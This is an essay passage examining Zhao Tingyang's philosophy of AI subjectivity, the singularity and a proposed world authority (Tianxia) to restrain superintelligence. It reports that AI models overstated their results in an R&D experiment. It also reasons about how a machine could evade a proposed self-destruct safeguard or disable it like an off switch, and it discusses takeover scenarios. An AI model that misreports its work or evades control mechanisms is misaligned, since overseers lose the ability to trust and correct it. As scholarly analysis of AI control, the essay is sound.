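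"Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that also supports Zhao's view. The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Although the models were given the problem and ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. These results do not establish the difference in kind that Zhao claims, because low scores can rise.

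The philosopher Sun Zhouxing sets a much lower standard for art. In Yicai's interview *来自哲学与艺术的思考* (2026) ("Thoughts from philosophy and art"), he says that AI can surprise us, and that if unexpected change is art, then AI creates art. But dice can surprise us too, so surprise alone doesn't make something art.

### The four parts of subjectivity

In 2019 Zhao concentrated on language and reflection. His definition of 2026 requires a subject to have four things:

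- **Self-consciousness:** it knows who it is and chooses freely.
- **Systematic knowledge:** it can explain, infer and prove things within a system.
- **Creativity:** it can go beyond the material it already has.
- **Reflexivity:** it can turn its thought on itself and ask whether any system of knowledge is reasonable.

A model that talks fluently about its own rules does not necessarily show reflexivity, because explaining a rule takes only systematic knowledge, while reflexivity requires judging whether the rule should be kept. But a model will also offer that judgement if a user asks for it. Zhao must therefore mean a machine that raises the question for itself and thinks differently as a result, and he gives no test for that.

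If most human thinking is work, many people may never create anything in Zhao's sense, so his definition would also exclude them as subjects. He could require only the capacity to create, but then he would have to show that a machine that has not yet created anything lacks that capacity.

Zhao thinks the singularity, the point after which human affairs can no longer go on as before, will be marked by reflexivity, a machine's ability to examine its own thinking. Ray Kurzweil forecasts the singularity for 2045, based on the exponential growth of technology. Zhao gives no date, because he thinks no amount of computing power will bring it about without reflexivity. He observes that human beings do not know how their own reflexivity arises, and that AI knows even less. This is little reassurance, because evolution produced reflexive minds without anyone understanding how, and engineers might do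 the same by accident.

### Dual subjects and the end of the future

Zhao expects humans and AI to live as dual subjects after the singularity, in what he calls a complementary equilibrium. He regards the fear of extermination as a leftover from the fear of devils and monsters. He argues that AI would be bored without people because human thought and information, which are all it has to work with at present, will remain its best material. People would survive and the world would go on changing, but people would lose their future because they would no longer decide what came next. Zhao calls this the true end of history.

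People might not notice the loss, because it would come through things they wanted. Zhao thinks nothing can stop a technology that saves people effort and gives them pleasure. Bertrand quotes his warning that people can at least fight AI's bad consequences, but "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates". In the book, Zhao writes that people without work or anything to strive for will "lose happiness in happiness". Sun Zhouxing also foresees an age of long life and boredom, and wants people to prepare for it by sharing income differently and finding new sources of meaning. Zhao is gloomier, since he believes the decline has already begun. He says modern life has cut people off from first-hand experience and made them less creative and slower to notice problems.

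That decline undermines Zhao's reason for expecting people to survive. If people go on having new thoughts, AI has a reason to keep them, but then they still have a future. If they stop, AI no longer has that reason. Zhao could answer that AI would keep people for their experiences, which it can translate but cannot have itself. They would then survive much as livestock does, and Zhao says that humans could sink to the level of animals.

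His remark that world models will produce their own resources weakens the argument further. He insists only that human material will remain the best, so an AI without it would still have other sources. It could also read what people had already written, or keep only a few thousand people alive. Besides, boredom can't restrain a machine that is unable to suffer from it. Zhao warned in 2019 against giving AI human desires, and the craving for novelty is one of them. If its makers followed his advice, the machine would have one less reason to spare us.

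The prediction is easier to reconcile with his earlier fears. "De-existence" need not mean death, and in the interview Zhao says that AI's special risk is a subjectivity above the human kind, which would take away the meaning and value of human existence. The word "equilibrium" is harder to reconcile with those fears. Zhao had warned of a creature stronger than its makers, and an equilibrium is likely to last only if each side can withhold something the other needs, but people have little to withhold if AI can record whatever they think.

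### Living with another kind of mind

In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, the Xiamen University philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023) look forward to a world with several kinds of intelligent being. They list nine, from genetically enhanced humans to robot swarms and a superintelligent planet. In a society with room for only one, each new intelligence wipes out and replaces the last. Wang and Ma want people to aim instead for a positive-sum society, in which all sides gain. People would have to drop the principle that AI may only obey them, and give machines compassion and as much human wisdom and consciousness as possible. Zhao thinks this would be the most dangerous thing people could do.

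Wang and Ma appeal to game theory, but they do not show why a superior AI would cooperate. Suppose sharing the world is worth 5 to each side, while AI rule is worth 8 to AI and nothing to people. Sharing produces more in total, 10 instead of 8, but AI still does better by ruling. Zhao's argument from boredom has faults, but he at least identifies something that AI would lose.

They also argue that a self-aware AI could gain moral standing by declaring it, as they think humans did. They take the idea from John Searle, who explained institutions such as money and public office as statuses that people create by declaration. On Searle's account, however, a declaration works only if others accept it. Otherwise, anyone could become king by declaring it. People could then withhold recognition from an AI after all, which would matter if the AI cared about it.

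As a remedy, Sun and Wang propose basing AI governance on a balanced structure of two subjects, human and AI, which Zhao regards as a loss. In Yicai's report *学者论道AI浪潮* (2026) ("Scholars discuss the AI wave"), Tong Shijun of East China Normal University says that making a decision oneself differs in nature from having a machine make it entirely on one's behalf, and that people must never give up the first-person standpoint. On this view, people lose their subjectivity by handing over their decisions, not through the mere presence of a cleverer being. This seems closer to ordinary life, where people who have brilliant relatives still make their own decisions.

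Zhao's assumption that humans need to be the highest subjects is not obviously a Chinese one. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song explains why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. She points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so AI could be one more kind of higher being, and some scholars already consider treating it as a companion. The *Book of Changes* teaches that change is normal. All three traditions also tell people to improve themselves first, in this case before expecting to build a moral machine.

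Song also gives a simpler reason, that many of these philosophers doubt machines will surpass people. The mathematics of 2026 has made that doubt harder to maintain. They do worry about free will and the purpose of life, and Confucians worry especially about robots taking over the care of elderly parents.

Zhao also draws on the *Book of Changes*, but he reads it differently, as a book about how things can go on for ever. The last of its 64 figures, or hexagrams, is named 未济, "not yet completed". He can therefore welcome a great deal of change, but not a change that ends people's part in shaping the future.

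## Zhao's remedies: limits on AI and a world authority

Zhao thinks people can lose control of their lives to machines that have no will. In the *Guangming Daily* interview, he says that technology begins as a tool, then grows into a system that governs life, and people become its users. The final danger is that they become suppliers of resources to the system.

He gives no example, but money can serve as one. People with coins can spend them anywhere that takes cash, but if a city's shops stop taking it, people who pay by phone have to accept the payment company's terms. The company also records every purchase and can train its models on those records, so customers supply the system with data as well as use it.

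A system like this can serve its owners' will without having one of its own. Zhao therefore treats AI as a political problem too, and Zhou reports that the 2022 book calls for a new kind of politics to control capital and power. Zhao doubts that existing democracies can do this. In his conversation with Hanafi, he says they have become a "publicracy", in which political, financial and media powers shape what the public wants and then win its votes. If a company has taught voters to want its products, they are unlikely to vote to restrain it.

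### Abundant energy and a self-destruct mechanism

In the 2018 essay, Zhao set out some minimum conditions for a safe superintelligence. According to Ding's summary, one condition is boundless energy, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and the machine don't have to compete for resources.

Zhao's condition of boundless energy is hard to meet for a machine that can keep growing. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times the energy people now use. A superintelligence that started at today's human consumption and doubled it every year would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen years, including the light that falls on crops. So the condition works only if the machine's demand for energy is limited, and a machine with limited demand would already be less dangerous. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Zhao's later claim that all hostility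 comes from human desires and values, since a machine could fight people for electricity without having human desires or values.

Zhao's technical safeguard, which Ding calls a "self-destruction bomb", goes off if an AI tries to modify its own program. Engineers could build a simple version today by computing a short digital fingerprint of the approved program and having a separate device keep recomputing it. If one character of the program changed, the fingerprint would almost certainly change, and the device would wipe the machine.

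But such a device checks the program's text, not its meaning. A machine with its own language, which Zhao imagined a year after the essay, could leave every character in place but interpret them differently and act on the new interpretation. Language models already show a mild form of this problem, since a model with fixed weights behaves differently depending on the text it is given, which may include its own notes. A device that checked meaning would have to determine what the program would do, and Henry Rice, extending Turing's result, proved in 1953 that no program can answer such questions correctly for every program.

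A machine could also write a better machine without changing itself. Companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which doesn't require any model to rewrite itself. Engineers could make the bomb react to new programs as well, but it would then destroy every AI that writes software. A machine that learns is also changing itself, so somebody would have to define which changes are allowed.

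The bomb is still worth having. It would stop a machine from openly rewriting itself, as a Gödel machine does, and engineers could put it in hardware that the program cannot reach. But a machine with a goal would have the same reason to disable the bomb as to disable an off switch. A government would also have reason to disable the bomb if it feared that its enemies might set it off by altering a single character.

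### Only specialised AI

By 2026 Zhao advised against building a superintelligence at all. In the interview he guesses that people and AI would cooperate best if people built specialised AI instead of general AI and developed neither creativity nor reflexivity in machines. People would remain the leaders and decision-makers. Otherwise, he says, they will become *feiwu* (废物), good-for-nothings.

Zhao weakens this advice by counting programming among the specialised kinds of AI. AI is software, so a machine that excels at programming can produce all the other specialised kinds. A company could buy ten specialised systems and have the programming system write the software that coordinates them, and it is unclear when the company would have built a general AI and broken Zhao's rule.

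The advice could also hold back science, as Zhao partly admits. He believes the human brain has reached its limit in calculating and handling information, and that people cannot take cosmology, biology or the study of complex systems much further without AI. He calls this a paradox, since AI may bring astonishing progress or reduce people to a lower form of life. Specialised systems can deliver some of the progress. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the shapes of proteins, and its makers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But such systems are less suited to questions that cross several fields.

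Zhao believes that nothing can stop a technology that saves people effort and gives them pleasure, and a general assistant probably does more of both than any specialised tool. If he is right, people will not follow his advice unless an authority strong enough to overrule governments makes them.

### Tianxia and the race between two powers

According to Zhou, Zhao believes that only a Tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks, and one important use of it would be to limit high-risk behaviour through global authority. Zhao gave Hanafi three principles for such a system.

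He calls the first the internalisation of the world, meaning a shared system with every nation inside it. Economists use "externality" for a harm that falls on people who had no say in it, such as smoke that drifts across a border. Superintelligence is an extreme case, since one laboratory could endanger everyone on Earth. Members of a system that included every nation would have to treat that danger as their own. Such a system would also bring every capable country into a ban on superintelligence, which would achieve little if even one stayed out.

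The second principle, relational rationality, puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of increasing one's own gain. Zhao bases it on self-preservation rather than kindness. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, he argues that people can live only if they let others live, because otherwise they will suffer unbearable retaliation.

The third principle, Confucian improvement, is stricter than Pareto improvement, the usual standard in economics. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains and nobody loses. Confucian improvement requires that one party gains if and only if all the others gain too.

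Suppose two powers, A and B, each decide whether to race towards stronger AI or hold back. In this invented example, A's payoff is listed first.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

A and B are both racing at first, and each gets 2. If B drops out, A rises to 4 and B stays at 2. This is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one, because B gains nothing. If both hold back, each rises to 3, which is an improvement by both standards.

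But joint restraint doesn't last, because either power can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing alone, leaving the other with 2. If both practised relational rationality, they would stay at 3, but a power that did so alone would get only 2. This is the case for a world authority. If the authority fines a racer more than 1, each power does best to hold back, whatever the other does. If it catches racers only half the time, the fine has to be more than 2. Detecting racers would be a serious problem, because even though a large data centre is hard to hide, a better training method may take up only a few pages.

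The example also shows that Confucian improvement does not by itself favour restraint. If A raced alone and gave B one of its four points, both would again have 3. A monopoly that shared its profits could therefore meet Zhao's standard. To rule it out, he needs his separate claim that a superintelligence would displace everyone, including its owner, so A would never get the four points. But if all governments believed this, they would have no reason to race, so an authority is needed to stop them only if some don't believe it.

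The standard is also too strict as a general rule for world politics. A cure for malaria would fail it if Iceland gained nothing. Zhao could answer that countries should bargain over many changes at once, so that each gains from the whole package, but then any country could block the package until it got more.

### Why rivals might accept it

Zhao uses what he calls the imitation test to argue that self-interested rivals would come to accept coexistence. Players in a lawless world each pursue their own interest and copy whatever works for others, so no trick gives anyone an advantage for long. A strategy that defeats itself once everyone uses it is irrational, and Zhao thinks that only a strategy that puts coexistence first keeps working.

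In the example above, racing alone earns 4 until the other power copies it, and then both get 2. Restraint earns 3 when both adopt it, so it passes the test. But Zhao also calls coexistence evolutionarily stable, which further requires that a few players who try something else do worse than those who coexist. Among restrained players, a lone racer gets 4 while two restrained players who meet get 3 each, so imitators would copy the racer. The test identifies the strategy that would be best if everyone adopted it, but it doesn't show that everyone will adopt it.

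The threat of retaliation can close this gap. Suppose the powers play repeatedly, and *d* is the probability that another round follows each one. Each power holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A power that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so breaking the truce brings no net gain if *d* is at least 1/2.

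Countries that trade with each other or share a fishing ground easily meet this condition, because they expect to deal with each other for decades. Zhao's explanation of how rivals learn to coexist is weakest for superintelligence, the technology he most wants to restrain. The condition may not hold there, because the first power to build a superintelligence and keep control of it might leave its rival unable to retaliate.

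### Who would hold the authority?

Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty (about 1046 to 256 BC), which he considers the only Tianxia system ever practised. He says it proved that perpetual peace was possible, at least in a region with a fairly uniform culture. This is too generous, since the Zhou came to power by conquering the Shang, their kings lost most of their authority after 771 BC, and the dynasty's last two centuries fell in the Warring States period. The China Story's *Tianxia 天下* mentions critics who think the theory misreads the Zhou example. Even some of Zhao's Chinese supporters, who find the idea beautiful, call it utopian and see no practical way to achieve it.

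William Callahan of the London School of Economics made a more damaging criticism. His article *Chinese visions of world order* (2008) treats Tianxia as an idea that was central to more than two thousand years of Chinese empire. He concludes that it offers "a new hegemony that reproduces China's hierarchical empire for the twenty-first century", a line quoted in the survey *Whither Chinese IR*. The survey also cites Hun Joon Kim, who thinks China's neighbours submitted to the old order because China was so much more powerful. Kim considers it a myth that they submitted willingly out of admiration for China's culture and morals.

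A review of his book *All under Heaven* points out that Zhao would deny wanting any kind of Chinese dominance. He says that a modern Tianxia must rest on a "compatible universalism" that includes all civilisations, and that no single civilisation may claim to speak for the world. When Hanafi asked him how China measures up, he answered that Tianxia is a concept for the whole world and that he was "not sure if China could be considered a Tianxia paradigm". But he did accept China as a smaller example, crediting it with a tradition of "one country, many systems", begun under the Han dynasty, that reduced conflict between cultures and religions. Beijing's recent treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans is hard to reconcile with that tradition.

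He also has a moral rule that counts against imposing any hierarchy. The traditional Golden Rule tells people not to do to others what they would not like done to themselves. Zhao objects that this lets whoever is acting decide what is good for everyone, and changes the rule to "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them". Under the old rule, the head of a laboratory who would gladly risk his own life to build a superintelligence could expose everyone else to the same risk. Under Zhao's version, he would have to find out whether they accept it.

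These replies answer the charge that Zhao wants an empire, but they do not explain who would run the authority or how anyone could remove its leaders. Zhao also cannot control how others use his idea. According to China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025), the Chinese state cares less about the substance of Tianxia than about its usefulness in discrediting the American-led order.

A world authority over AI would be very valuable to any state that captured it. Its officials would decide which systems were too risky, so they could license their friends' companies and close their rivals'. They would need access to data centres everywhere, and perhaps the strongest AI to help search them. In a world with no outside, their opponents would have nowhere to go. Zhao worries about technical systems that turn people into users, and the authority could become the largest such system.

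### Smart democracy and help from AI

Zhao's proposal for who should decide is what he calls smart democracy, though he makes it for politics in general. Each voter has one vote for a candidate or option and one vote against, and the one with the largest surplus of votes for over votes against wins. In his example, A gets 51% for and 31% against, a surplus of 20 points, while B gets 41% for and 11% against, a surplus of 30. A would win an ordinary election, but Zhao gives the win to B because he thinks that what people dislike matters even more than what they like. If the surpluses are equal, the one with more votes in favour wins.

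A committee of scientists then votes on whether to approve the result. The people thus decide what is desirable, and the experts decide what is feasible. Zhao describes the mixture as about 50% modern democracy, 20% Plato's philosopher king and 30% Jizi. Jizi was a Shang nobleman who is said to have advised the Zhou king to weigh his own opinion against those of his ministers, the common people and two kinds of oracle.

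The votes against could have strange effects. Suppose that 48% of voters support one party, 47% support its rival, and each group casts its negative votes against the other's party. A candidate with the remaining 5%, whom nobody voted against, then wins with a surplus of 5 points, because neither big party has a surplus of more than 1 point.

Hanafi objected to the committee, asking who would nominate the experts, given that they often divide along political lines. Zhao admitted that there is no perfect solution and proposed relying on reputation, for example by choosing leading scientists who have won major prizes. He added that there are ways to cut off secret financial links. Reputation would not settle much on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton has warned that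 AI may take control from people, and LeCun has dismissed such fears. Even if the experts agreed that a system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they could not determine from science whether that risk was acceptable. The answer depends on what people want, which Zhao leaves to the voters.

Zhao hopes that AI itself will improve politics. He told Hanafi that a super AI might one day serve as an add-on to human minds, or even work with them in an "AI-human trans-subjectivity" that would be smarter and less ideological. He also imagines using the internet and AI to help build a new encyclopedia that would give equal respect to the knowledge of every civilisation.

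The encyclopedia fits Zhao's other views, since a tool could help compile it, but his hope for super AI fits them less well. In Zhao's terms, a super AI is an independent subject, which he now advises people not to build. He did say he was speaking in a visionary sense, and the conversation was in August 2023, three years before the *Guangming Daily* interview. But even in 2026 he expects humans and AI to become dual subjects with some form of trans-subjectivity between them. He seems to think a shared mind would be the best outcome if people don't follow his advice.

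Zhao also accepts that his advice may fail. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) includes his recommendation of a book by Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, who thinks technical responses such as alignment are not enough and wants a contract of mutual benefit between people and superintelligence. Zhao praises the book as timely but adds that all response strategies "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective". He hopes humanity will have time to find better ones.

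Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wants to gain some of that time by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes that companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days so far. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports both safety talks with China and export controls against it, which by Zhao's standard still treats China as an outsider.
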